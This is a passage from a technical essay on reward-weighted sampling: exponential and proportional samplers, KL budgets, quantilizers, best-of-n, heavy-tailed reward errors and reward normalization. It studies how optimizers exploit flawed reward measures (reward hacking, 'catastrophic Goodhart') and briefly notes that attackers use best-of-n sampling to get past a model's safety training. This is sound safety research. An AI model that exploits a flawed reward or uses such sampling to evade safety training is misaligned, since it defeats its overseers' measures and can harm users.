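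Eysenbach and Levine found that policies with more randomness coped better with unexpected changes. When they displaced a puck that a simulated robot was pushing, only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient handled the larger displacements. When they moved the hole in a peg-insertion task by 1.5 to 2 centimeters, the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded and the ordinary one did not. They emphasize that robustness appears only at relatively large entropy coefficients, but whether a coefficient counts as large depends on the reward scale.

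### What exponential sampling guarantees at any scale

If μ(x) is zero, then μ(x)exp(βR(x)) is zero for every finite reward, so changing the reward's unit or zero point can't make the system sample an option that the base excludes. The same is true of proportional sampling. This is the strongest of the surviving guarantees, but it holds only if the base gives the option a probability of exactly zero. A language model typically gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so a designer who wants this guarantee needs a filter that removes the forbidden options.

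Options with exactly equal rewards also keep their base odds under both rules, because a change of scale leaves their rewards equal. Under proportional sampling, however, moving the zero point can make both rewards zero, and the sampler then never picks either option. Exact ties are common when a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but rare when a neural network produces the score. Keeping the base odds also preserves any strong preference the base has between tied options, as in the earlier example of a problem with two correct solutions.

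If x has at least as high a reward as y, neither rule lowers the odds of x against y below the base odds. Both rules also keep the expected reward at or above the base distribution's. Pitis adds that the expected return of an exponential sampler never falls as β rises, so a larger multiplier can't lower the expected reward measured in the old unit. These guarantees apply only to the measured reward. When the measure is wrong, the same property guarantees that the sampler won't correct it, as with the two images.

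*Exponential families from a single KL identity* proves that an exponential sampler has the smallest KL divergence from the base among all distributions with the same expected reward. This remains true after a change in the unit of reward, although the sampler's expected reward and divergence both change.

Proportional sampling isn't guaranteed to reach its expected reward with the least possible divergence from the base. With rewards 1, 2 and 3 and a uniform base, its expected reward is 2.33 and its divergence is 0.0872 nats. Exponential sampling at β = 0.52 gets the same expected reward with 0.0852 nats. The difference is small here, and proportional sampling does make the best trade between expected log R and divergence. But adding a constant b to every reward changes log R to log(R + b), so the sampler is then optimal for a different quantity.

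The best-trade result holds only if the total weight is finite. If rewards have no upper limit, the total can be infinite at every positive β, and changing the unit of reward does not make it finite.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, its probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx). Because this must hold for every positive t, the definition doesn't depend on the unit. Multiplying X by a only replaces t with at, and adding b only multiplies exp(−tx) by a constant.

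Their first theorem is that, for any heavy-tailed distribution, there are other distributions with an average as high as you like and a KL divergence from the original as close to zero as you like. The proof picks a high threshold T and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/T, for a constant c. The average then rises by roughly c or more, because the values above T are at least T. The KL divergence is about c/T times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability was raised. With a heavy tail, this shrinks to zero as T grows.

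The table shows the construction with c = 10 for two error distributions. The probability that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1 in the heavy-tailed distribution, and e⁻ˣ in the light-tailed one.

| Error | Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Rise in average error | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
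| Light-tailed | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| Light-tailed | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

In the second row, the system behaves like the base model 99.999% of the time, so its average true utility can be almost the same as the base model's. Its average reward is still 15 higher because it occasionally produces an output with an enormous error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They extend the theorem to language models, which generate text token by token and receive a reward for the finished text.

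Dividing all the rewards by 1,000 doesn't fix this, because a larger c restores the gain and a higher threshold makes the divergence as small as before. A real language model with a limited text length has finitely many outputs, so its rewards have a maximum and a low enough β does keep the sampler near the base. But suppose one output has a reward of a million and a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸, while the rewards of ordinary outputs differ by about 1. Once β exceeds roughly 0.00004, the sampler produces the extreme output most of the time. Below that, a difference of 1 between ordinary outputs changes their odds by less than 0.005%. Rescaling shrinks useful and harmful differences by the same factor, so no β lets the reward guide choices among ordinary outputs without also making the extreme output dominate.

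A non-affine transformation, such as clipping the reward at a maximum, can help. But Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

The theorem shows that bad policies with high reward and low divergence exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both reward and divergence without limit, which may allow true utility to rise too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL divergence near a fixed target, because a policy can then gain reward most easily by making its rare exploits more extreme.

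Light-tailed error is much less dangerous if it is independent of true utility. In that case, Kwa and colleagues prove, average true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that utility itself has no upper limit. Independence is essential. In their counterexample, utility is normally distributed, and the error is a wide normal distribution centered on zero when utility lies between −1 and 1 and exactly zero otherwise. Selecting for very high reward then finds large errors, since they are more common than very high utility. (Kwa and colleagues put the limiting average utility at 0. It is in fact 1, because within the noisy range a higher utility needs a less extreme error, but it still doesn't grow.)

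They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. A search for adversarial texts found some with higher scores, but these were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

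### Later work on tails

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which is more sensitive to large changes in probability. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between the sampler and the base. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself and then takes the logarithm, so a rare but enormous ratio enters the average at full size. In the heavy-tailed rows of the table above, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, while the order-2 Rényi divergence rises from 11.5 to 18.4.

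Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise when reward tails shrink like exp(−x^θ) for any positive θ, including the heavy tails that occur when θ is below 1. At order 2, the best sampler under such a limit gives each option a weight of μ(x)(R(x) − t) if its reward exceeds a threshold t, and zero otherwise. This is sampling in proportion to reward with the zero of the reward scale set at t, which the divergence limit determines. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on reward models, Rényi penalties kept measured and true reward closer together than KL penalties did. The theorem limits reward inflation but doesn't guarantee that true utility will rise.

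In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n draws from the base distribution, so changing the reward's unit or zero point doesn't affect it. They assume that true reward has upper and lower limits and that the error is independent of it. As n grows, average true reward approaches its maximum if the errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, the average levels off below that maximum. With heavier tails, it eventually falls back to the base average, because an extreme score is then evidence of almost nothing except a large error.

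For Laplace errors of scale b, the plateau equals the average true reward of an exponential sampler that uses the true reward with β = 1/b. For example, if b is 1, half the base model's answers are correct, and true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, best-of-n levels off at 73% correct.

Scale invariance therefore does not guarantee safety. Rescaling the reward does not change which option best-of-n picks, but that option can be no better than a random draw from the base, or even worse. It can be worse if the errors are normal but vary most among options with low true reward, because the highest scores then come mainly from bad options.

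Gui and colleagues also tested 65 combinations of a reward model and a task on real answers from language models. In six of them, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than average, and all six involved the same code-writing benchmark. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32. Such failures were rare, but testing up to one value of n can't rule them out at higher values. In a simulation with only slightly heavy tails, true reward was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

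Papers differ in what they mean by "heavy-tailed." *Best-of-Tails* (2026) considers rewards with a maximum of 1 and uses the term when many responses score close to that maximum. No reward with a maximum is heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' strict sense.

### Fixing the scale once

A real system has one reward function, one β and one base distribution. If all three stay fixed, βR(x) is a definite number for every option, and scale-dependent claims about that system are either true or false. For example, if rewards span a range of 5, β = 1 and the bad options have a total probability of one in a million under the base distribution, the system picks a bad option in fewer than one draw in 6,000. This claim holds despite the rescaling test, but the test shows that the safety comes from these particular numbers, so a designer can't infer it from sampling alone.

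For someone else to check the claim, the designer has to record β and the exact version of the reward function, including any rescaling, clipping or constant added between the reward model and the sampler. A useful summary is β × reward range, the logarithm of the largest factor by which the sampler can change the odds between two options. This product stays the same if someone changes the unit of reward and adjusts β to match. For proportional sampling, the record must include the reward's zero point and any minimum reward.

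The record should also include the base distribution. Some developers periodically reset the base model to the model they have trained so far and continue from there. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(βR) again, so k rounds have the same ideal end point as one round at kβ. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) points out this equivalence, and a record that gives the KL penalty but not the number of rounds would understate β by a factor of k. In the paper's experiments, measured reward ended up roughly where the formula predicts, but true reward was significantly higher with the resets than without them, a difference the formula does not predict.

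Retraining the reward model can invalidate a safety claim even if the new model ranks every option exactly as the old one did. If all the differences between rewards become 1.5 times as large, odds that were 100 to 1 relative to the base become 1,000 to 1. Developers often evaluate reward models by how accurately they rank answers, but ranking accuracy doesn't depend on scale, so these tests can't detect the change. The designer has to measure the spread of rewards again and either adjust β or recalculate every bound.

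A harder problem is that a more capable system may find options with rewards that no earlier system could reach, which widens the range even if nobody changes the reward function or β. If the range grows from 5 to 15, the 0.015% bound on the one-in-a-million set disappears, just as it would after tripling every reward. Proportional sampling is less sensitive, since an option with reward 15 is only three times as likely as an equally common one with reward 5.

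Adjusting β no longer fully solves the problem, because the reward differences between ordinary options haven't changed. Dividing β by three restores the old bound, but it also makes the system favor good ordinary options over poor ones much less strongly. Capping the reward at its documented maximum keeps the bound and avoids this problem, though the sampler then gives no extra weight to real improvements above the cap. A cap also doesn't change the base distribution. A more capable base model may produce sophisticated exploits more often, and if μ(B) rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the bound rises a thousandfold at any reward scale.

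## Fixing the strength of selection by distance from a base distribution

A designer can set β indirectly by deciding how far the sampler may move from its base distribution, then using the β that moves it that far. The distance is calculated from probabilities alone, so it doesn't depend on the reward's unit.

### A KL budget instead of a temperature

For a given reward R and base distribution, each inverse temperature β gives one exponential sampler. Replacing R with aR + b leaves the set of samplers unchanged, but the sampler that had inverse temperature β now has β/a. A designer who picks a sampler by a property of its probabilities, instead of by its β, therefore gets the same sampler whatever units the reward is measured in. The usual property is KL divergence from the base distribution, and a limit on this divergence is called a KL budget.

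To find the right β, we need to know how KL changes with it. By an identity in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, the KL divergence of an exponential sampler from its base is

β × (average reward under the sampler) − log Z,

where Z is the base distribution's average of exp(βR). The product rule gives two terms for the first part: the average reward, and β times the slope of the average reward. The slope of log Z is also the average reward, so these two cancel. The slope of the average reward is the variance of reward under the sampler, which leaves

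rate of change of KL = β × variance of R under the sampler.

The derivative of KL with respect to β is positive for β above zero unless all the rewards are equal, so KL increases from zero at β = 0 toward log(1/m), where m is the total base probability of the top-scoring options. Each KL budget below log(1/m) corresponds to exactly one β. A larger budget lets the sampler always pick a top-scoring option.

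The formula can also be used to solve for β. With the three options with rewards 1, 2 and 3, a uniform base and a KL budget of 0.5 nats, the KL at β = 1 is 0.266 and its slope is 0.424. A straight line with that slope reaches 0.5 at β = 1.55, where the actual KL is 0.497. One more step gives β = 1.56, where the KL reaches 0.5. If the rewards were 10, 20 and 30, the solution would be β = 0.156, with exactly the same probabilities. When there are too many options to list, the averages have to be estimated from samples, and rare high rewards can make the estimates unreliable.

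If rewards under the base distribution are normal with standard deviation σ, β can be calculated directly, without a search. A budget of K nats gives β = √(2K)/σ and raises the average reward by σ√(2K). Doubling all the rewards doubles σ and halves β.

A budget doesn't remove every dependence on scale. In proportional sampling, it can be used to choose the reward exponent, but the result still depends on where the reward's zero is. Language-model developers also tend to budget the average KL over many prompts and use a single β for all prompts. If a grader scores mathematics out of 100 and essays out of 10, the mathematics prompts will probably use most of the budget. Giving each prompt its own budget avoids this.

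### Automatic temperature tuning

Reinforcement learning researchers have long used such budgets because expected rewards keep changing during training. Relative entropy policy search (REPS), from 2010, limits the KL divergence between successive policies and solves for the temperature at each update. Maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), from 2018, brought a similar limit to neural networks. In the same year, soft actor-critic (SAC) gained a rule that adjusts the temperature to keep the policy's entropy near a target.

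*GeMPO* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a recent version of this approach to train simulated robots. For each situation, the method draws 64 candidate actions from the current policy, estimates the long-run value of each, and turns the values into weights. It raises the temperature if the weights' KL divergence from equal weights is above a set target, and lowers it if the divergence is below. Ma and colleagues explain that a fixed temperature works poorly because the right temperature depends on the size of the estimated values, which drifts too much during training.

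The budget was 2 nats for most tasks, 1.5 for one and 2.5 for another. With 64 candidates, spreading the weight evenly over about nine of them gives a divergence of 2 nats, while spreading it over about 14 gives 1.5 and over about five gives 2.5. The best budget varied by task, so the designer still has to tune a number, but that number no longer depends on the reward's unit.

Ma and colleagues also tried weights that rise linearly or with the square of the value, tuning the temperature in the same way. Across six locomotion tasks, average scores were 117% of SAC's with exponential or square weights and 113% with linear weights. The shape of the weighting made little difference on these tasks once a budget controlled its strength.

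The base distribution in this method is the previous policy, which changes after every update. A budget of 2 nats per update keeps training stable but doesn't limit how far the policy can move from its starting point over many updates. A safety argument that relies on staying close to a trusted base needs a budget for the distance from that base.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits a different distance from the base distribution. It samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by reward, so at q = 0.01 it picks at random from the top 1%. At q = 1 it samples from the whole base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer. Because it uses only the order of the rewards, any change that preserves that order leaves it unchanged, even a non-affine one such as squaring positive rewards.

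Its safety guarantee follows from a limit on each option's probability. Restricting the base to a fraction q and renormalizing multiplies the probability of each surviving option by 1/q and sets the rest to zero. (An option that straddles the cutoff gets a smaller factor.) So if Q(x) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing x, then Q(x) ≤ μ(x)/q. Now let c(x) be any cost that the reward leaves out, with c(x) never negative. Then

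expected cost = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ μ(x)c(x)/q = (1/q) × expected cost under the base.

At q = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 100 times the expected cost under the base distribution, and this bound holds even if no one knows what the cost is.

*When to use quantilization* points out that quantilizing gets the most reward for any given limit on the ratio between an option's probability and its probability under the base distribution. If that limit is 1/q, the best policy gives the highest-reward option as much probability as the limit allows, then does the same for the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is how a quantilizer assigns them. Exponential sampling gets the most reward for a given limit on KL divergence from the base distribution.

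The assumption that costs can't be negative matters a lot. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, splits the true value of an action into the stated reward and an unstated part. He supposes that the unstated part averages at least −k under the base and never exceeds c. The quantilizer's expected true value is then at least its expected stated reward minus

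k/q + c(1 − q)/q.

With k = 0.01, q = 0.01 and c = 0, the loss is guaranteed to be no more than 1. If c = 1, so that some actions can have a hidden benefit of 1, the limit rises to 100. This is because large hidden benefits could offset large hidden costs in the base distribution's average, and the quantilizer might select the costly actions and leave out the beneficial ones. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the loss has no guaranteed limit unless the quantilizer just copies the base distribution.

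Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with a flawed reward, using human demonstrations as the base. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but received reward for leaning forward. An ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. A quantilizer trained on the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations did substantially better than both this learner and a system that copied all the demonstrations. On the other two tasks, a car between two hills and a pinball game, quantilizers beat the reinforcement learners but did slightly worse than plain copying. Only pinball met the conditions of the guarantee, so meeting them didn't predict where quantilizing would improve on the base.

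### Best-of-n

Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n draws from the base distribution μ, has a similar guarantee. It can choose x only if x is among the draws, which has probability at most nμ(x), so its expected cost is at most n times that of the base distribution.

Any rule that picks one of n draws from the base distribution can make an option at most n times as likely as it is under the base. Soft best-of-n, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyzes, is one such rule, and it picks among the draws with weights exponential in reward. Its results depend on the unit of reward, but the limit holds at every β.

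*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n picks an output x. If no two outputs have the same reward, this probability is F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the base probability of getting a reward no higher than x's and F⁻(x) is the base probability of getting a strictly lower one. The first term is the chance that no draw beats x, and the second is the chance that every draw has a lower reward than x.

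Researchers often state the KL divergence of best-of-n from its base as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.62 nats for n = 100. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound. If the base produces two equally likely outcomes, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when n² times the largest base probability is far below one, so that the same outcome rarely comes up twice.

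Both guarantees apply to a single choice. A system that quantilizes each of ten successive steps at q = 0.1 can make a complete ten-step plan 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The system has to quantilize over whole plans to keep the factor at 10.

### An average log ratio is not a worst ratio

These limits have different effects on a rare exploit, as the million-plan example shows with its 999 good plans and one exploit. The last column uses the values given earlier for careful review, where the exploit is worth 0. Tied plans share their probability evenly.

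| Sampler | KL from base (nats) | Good plans | Exploit | Average measured reward | Average value under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.37 | 10% | 0.01% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.34 | 9.5% | 0.01% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Exponential, β = 1.17 | 0.34 | 0.3% | 3.6% | 1.33 | 0.97 |
| Exponential, β = 1.44 | 3.62 | 0.3% | 31% | 3.76 | 0.70 |

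The quantilizer and best-of-100 both pick the exploit about once in 10,000 draws. An exponential sampler with a budget of 3.62 nats, the standard figure for best-of-100, picks it almost a third of the time. The true KL of best-of-100 is only 0.34 nats here because so many plans tie, but an exponential sampler with that smaller budget still picks the exploit 360 times as often as best-of-100 does. (Giving every plan a very slightly different reward would break the ties and bring the true KL close to 3.62 without noticeably changing how often best-of-100 picks the exploit.)

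At β = 1.44, the exploit is about 306,000 times as likely as under the base, but the KL divergence is only 3.62 nats because KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. The logarithm of 306,000 is 12.6, and the exploit has a probability of 31%, so it contributes 3.9 nats. The other plans are less likely than under the base, which brings the total down to 3.62.

A general limit follows from the same arithmetic. If a set of options has base probability m and the sampler has a budget of K nats, the set's probability is at most

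(K + log 2) / log(1/m).

For a base probability of one in a million and a budget of 3.62 nats, this limit is 31%, so the exponential sampler comes very close to the worst that the budget allows. A lower base probability helps little, since a set with a base probability of one in a trillion could still reach 16%. Guaranteeing that an option with a base probability of one in a million stays below one in 10,000 would require a budget of about 0.0004 nats, which permits almost no selection.

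Rényi divergence shows this difference because it gives more weight to large ratios than KL does. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives upper bounds for best-of-n at every order. For n = 100, the bound rises from 3.62 nats at order 1, which is KL, to 3.92 at order 2, and approaches log 100, or 4.61, as the order goes to infinity. In that limit, the divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio. It is 12.6 for the exponential sampler in the last row of the table.

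Calibrating β against human review earlier in this example barely improved on the base, with an average value of 1.0016, but the table shows that the quantilizer and best-of-100 reach 1.10. They do better because they raise the odds of good plans about as much as those of the exploit. An exponential sampler always raises the exploit's odds more, since the exploit has a higher reward.

With a KL budget, β depends on every option's reward, so the exploit also affects how often the other plans are drawn. This dependence is why changing the reward's unit or zero point need not change the result, despite the earlier proof about fixed weights. The exploit uses nearly all of the 3.62-nat budget. If someone deletes it and keeps the budget the same, β rises from 1.44 to 7.4, and good plans go from 0.3% of draws to 62%.

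A limit on the worst ratio restricts brilliant plans as well as exploits. If the plan with reward 10 were a real breakthrough, the quantilizer would still choose it only once in 10,000 draws. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects to limited optimization on these grounds. It predicts that such methods would restrict all of a system's planning and execution, and so reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard. The objection is strongest for tasks where only very rare options are useful. A quantilizer loses little when one option in a hundred is good enough.

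### The base distribution becomes the arbitrary choice

All these methods remove the effect of the reward's unit by setting the strength of selection according to distance from the base distribution μ. The result then depends on the choice of μ. Even a uniform μ is not neutral, because it depends on how we count the options.

Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among 11 answers with equal rewards, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. If the base distribution is uniform over answers, the model expresses the shared meaning 91% of the time and gives the distinct answer 9% of the time. If the base were uniform over meanings, each meaning would come up half the time. For an exponential sampler, listing an option k times has the same effect on its total odds as adding log(k)/β to its reward, so at β = 1, listing it ten times has the same effect as adding 2.3 units of reward.

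As a remedy, Pitis discusses the nested logit model from economics, which first chooses a group of similar options and then an option within it, with a separate inverse temperature for each stage. If the inverse temperature between groups is half the one within groups, ten equally good paraphrases count as √10, or about 3.2, distinct answers. Against one other equally good answer, their share falls from 91% to 76%. As the ratio of the between-group to the within-group inverse temperature approaches zero, the ten paraphrases count as a single answer. Changing the unit of reward doesn't affect this ratio, but someone still has to choose the ratio and decide which answers belong together.

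Duplicates can make a quantilizer's guarantee useless without violating it. Suppose the exploit in the million-plan example can be written in 10,000 trivially different ways, and each counts as a separate plan in the base distribution. Exploits then have a base probability of about 1% and fill 99% of the top 1% by reward, so the quantilizer picks one almost every time, which the bound allows.

One object can also have several descriptions. In the usual text notation for molecules, ethanol can be written as CCO or OCC, so a uniform base over strings favors molecules with many spellings. GFlowNets trained on finished molecules correct for the number of construction routes. If the finished objects are strings, however, each spelling still counts separately.

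Having multiple descriptions can also count against an option. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) study exponential sampling in which the reward is the base model's own log-probability, so each text's base probability is raised to a power above one. Suppose the base model gives one answer a 60% chance, split evenly over ten wordings, and another answer a 40% chance in a single wording. Squaring the probabilities gives the ten wordings a combined weight of 0.036 and the single wording 0.16, so the first answer drops from 60% to 18%. Consistent with this, Tomihari and Sato prove that, compared with sharpening each word choice separately, such sampling favors openings whose continuations are more concentrated.

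When options are continuous, a uniform base depends on the choice of coordinates rather than on how the options are counted. Suppose a robot must cover 100 meters at a speed between 1 and 10 meters per second. If the base is uniform over speeds, speeds below 2 meters per second have a probability of 11%. If it is uniform over travel times, which run from 10 to 100 seconds, those speeds have a probability of 56%. Neither description is more natural. Pitis notes that SAC uses a uniform measure in whatever action coordinates its designer chose.

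The choice of units also affects automatic tuning. Expressing an action in millimeters instead of meters adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to its entropy, so the same entropy target corresponds to a different amount of randomness in each unit. Coordinates matter when someone sets up the base distribution, but once the base is fixed, changing them doesn't affect the KL divergence from it, because both probability densities are rescaled by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio.

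### A base that already contains harm

Using a language model or a record of human behavior as the base distribution avoids some of these problems, because the frequencies come from data rather than from counting options. But the guarantees then depend on how often that behavior is harmful. If 2% of base actions are harmful and q = 0.01, the upper bound on the probability of harm is 200%, which is useless. If the harmful actions also score highest, the quantilizer always picks one of them.

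*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes quantilizers as attractive because their safety requires trusting only the collection of actions as a whole, not each individual action. It then asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Human demonstrations are an obvious candidate, but people sometimes commit fraud or sabotage, which may score well on a flawed reward. A model trained to imitate people may also assign a probability of one in 10,000 to something that people do once in a billion times, and the guarantee would then be based on the higher probability.

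Attackers already use best-of-n sampling against language models. Beirami and colleagues mention that it is an effective way to bypass a model's safety training. The attacker samples many responses and keeps the most harmful one, which works if the model has even a small chance of producing a harmful response.

### What could justify a value

A designer still has to choose q, n or the KL budget. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) listed a quantilizer that sets its own threshold as an open question.

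The best justification for a particular q starts from the base's rate of harm and the highest acceptable rate. Suppose the base causes a certain accident once in a million actions, the system will take 1,000 actions, and the acceptable chance of any such accident is 1%. The expected number of accidents is at most 1,000 × 0.000001/q, so q must be at least 0.1 to guarantee that limit. Checking the base rate is the hard part, because it would take about 3 million draws from the base without an accident to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

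Another approach is to choose the q that maximizes the true value guaranteed by Carey's bound. This weighs expected reward against k/q, so k has to be in the same unit as the reward. The scale of the reward, which quantilizing had made irrelevant, therefore matters again when choosing q.

The main evidence on KL budgets comes from plotting true performance against distance from the base distribution. Leo Gao and colleagues did this in 2023, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and weaker models trained on its preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarizes their result as the gold reward rising like the square root of the KL divergence and then declining. A designer with such a curve could set the budget near its peak.

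Aouad and colleagues ask how the budget should grow with the amount of preference data. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons between pairs of responses and a budget of K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

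The first limit is the square-root law for normal rewards. The second holds because the data cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the comparisons provide no basis for ranking responses outside the data. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget that grows like log(pM). Ten times as much data raises the recommended budget by about 2.3 nats, whatever the reward's unit. In their tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the predicted growth explained between 97% and 99% of the variation.

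This is more useful for deciding how a budget should grow than how large it should be. With 300,000 comparisons, the largest dataset in the experiments, and p = 0.01, the upper limit stops rising at a budget of 8.7 nats, while the gain that the theory guarantees is achievable stops rising at 2.0 nats. The value of p is also a guess. More important for safety, the reward model's mistakes in this setting come from having too little data, and the setting includes no rare exploits of the measure.

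Results from one kind of training may not transfer to another. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained with GRPO to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL at step 45 was about 0.007, but GRPO software commonly logs KL per token. If that is the case here, the KL over a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats. Anyone who copies a budget from a published curve has to check which KL the curve shows, and whether it covers a token, an answer or an average over prompts.

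## Normalizing the reward by its range, spread or rank

A designer can also remove the unit from the reward itself by scaling each option's reward relative to the others before sampling. Designers usually divide the reward by the range from worst to best or by the standard deviation, or replace it with the option's rank. The normalized reward has no unit, so β has none either, and β = 1 has the same effect whether the original scores were in dollars or cents.

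But the effect of β = 1 depends heavily on the method. The table shows exponential sampling on the million-plan example, where ordinary plans have reward 1, good plans have reward 2 and the exploit has reward 10.

| Normalized by | Ordinary, good, exploit | Exploit's probability, β = 1 | Exploit's probability, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0, 0.11, 1 | 0.0003% | 2.2% |
| Spread | −0.03, 30.4, 274 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
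| Rank | 0.999, 0.999999, 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

Using β = 1 after range normalization is the same as using β = 0.11 on the original rewards, and using β = 1 after spread normalization is the same as using β = 30.4. Normalizing removes the arbitrary unit, but whether the system then picks the exploit almost never or almost always depends on the method.

### Range: from worst to best

Range normalization replaces R with

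(R − worst) / (best − worst),

which runs from 0 to 1. If every reward becomes aR + b, the b cancels in each difference and the a cancels in the ratio, so the method removes any positive affine transformation. It doesn't remove other changes. Squaring the rewards 1, 2 and 10 moves the good plans from 0.11 to 0.03.

The method also appears in welfare economics, where adding up several people's utilities requires a common unit. In 1999, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens proposed rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them, a rule they called relative utilitarianism. They derived it from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for collective choice. Under this rule, nobody gains influence by expressing their preferences in larger numbers.

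Normalized rewards differ by at most 1, so exponential sampling changes the odds between any two options by at most a factor of e^β. The earlier bound on a set of bad options B becomes μ(B) × e^β, which no longer depends on the reward's unit. At β = 1, if the set's base probability is one in a million, its probability after reweighting stays below three in a million.

The same limit also keeps the probability of good options low. At β = 1, 99.9% of draws are ordinary plans, and raising β favors the exploit before it favors the good plans. At β = 10, the exploit gets 2.2% of the draws and the 999 good plans together get 0.3%. Under proportional sampling, range normalization has the same effect as subtracting 1 from every reward, which gave the exploit a probability of 0.9%.

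Range normalization needs the worst and best rewards, which a sample can easily miss. If a designer draws 1,000 of the million plans, there is a 37% chance that all of them are ordinary, which makes the measured range zero and the formula undefined. There is a 63% chance that the sample contains at least one good plan but no exploit. The measured range is then 1 instead of 9, and at β = 1 the system picks the exploit 0.8% of the time, about 3,000 times as often as with the true range.

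Measures of irrationality in decision theory can also depend on the scale of utility. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, study people whose choices almost satisfy the axioms of expected utility. They prove that if the violations are no larger than ε, a utility function that describes the person's actual choices is close to one that obeys expected utility exactly. For a gamble with three possible prizes, the two functions differ by less than 2ε. But multiplying both by 1,000 would make the gap 1,000 times as large, so they call their work "meaningless without some canonical normalization". They normalize by the range, setting the utility of the worst gamble to 0 and the best to 1. As with rewards, the measure then depends on the extremes, so adding a vastly better prize would make the same inconsistency among small prizes look negligible.

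### Spread: dividing by the standard deviation

Range normalization ignores how the options are distributed between the extremes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord addressed this problem in work on moral uncertainty published in 2020. Someone unsure which of several moral theories is right may want to combine their scores for each action, but each theory uses its own unit. Under range normalization, a theory that rates one action as extraordinarily bad and the rest as similar has almost no influence on the choice among the rest. The three argued that scaling every theory's scores to the same variance is the best way to give the theories equal influence.

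To normalize by spread, a sampler divides the reward by its standard deviation under the base distribution. Practitioners usually subtract the mean first, which doesn't affect exponential sampling. Like range normalization, this method cancels all positive affine transformations of the reward and no others.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation works well when they are roughly normal. By the formula for a KL budget, a normalized β then moves the sampler β²/2 nats from its base, so β = 1 moves it half a nat. In the million-plan example, β = 1 moves it 13.8 nats because the rewards are far from normal. Almost all are equal, so the standard deviation is only 0.033, and the exploit lies 274 standard deviations above an ordinary plan.

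This failure is general, because an option with base probability m can lie up to about 1/√m standard deviations above the mean, while at β = 1 a lead of roughly log(1/m) is enough to make up for its rarity. For an option with a base probability of one in a million, the lead can reach about 1,000 standard deviations, and 13.8 is enough. The gap is even wider for rarer options.

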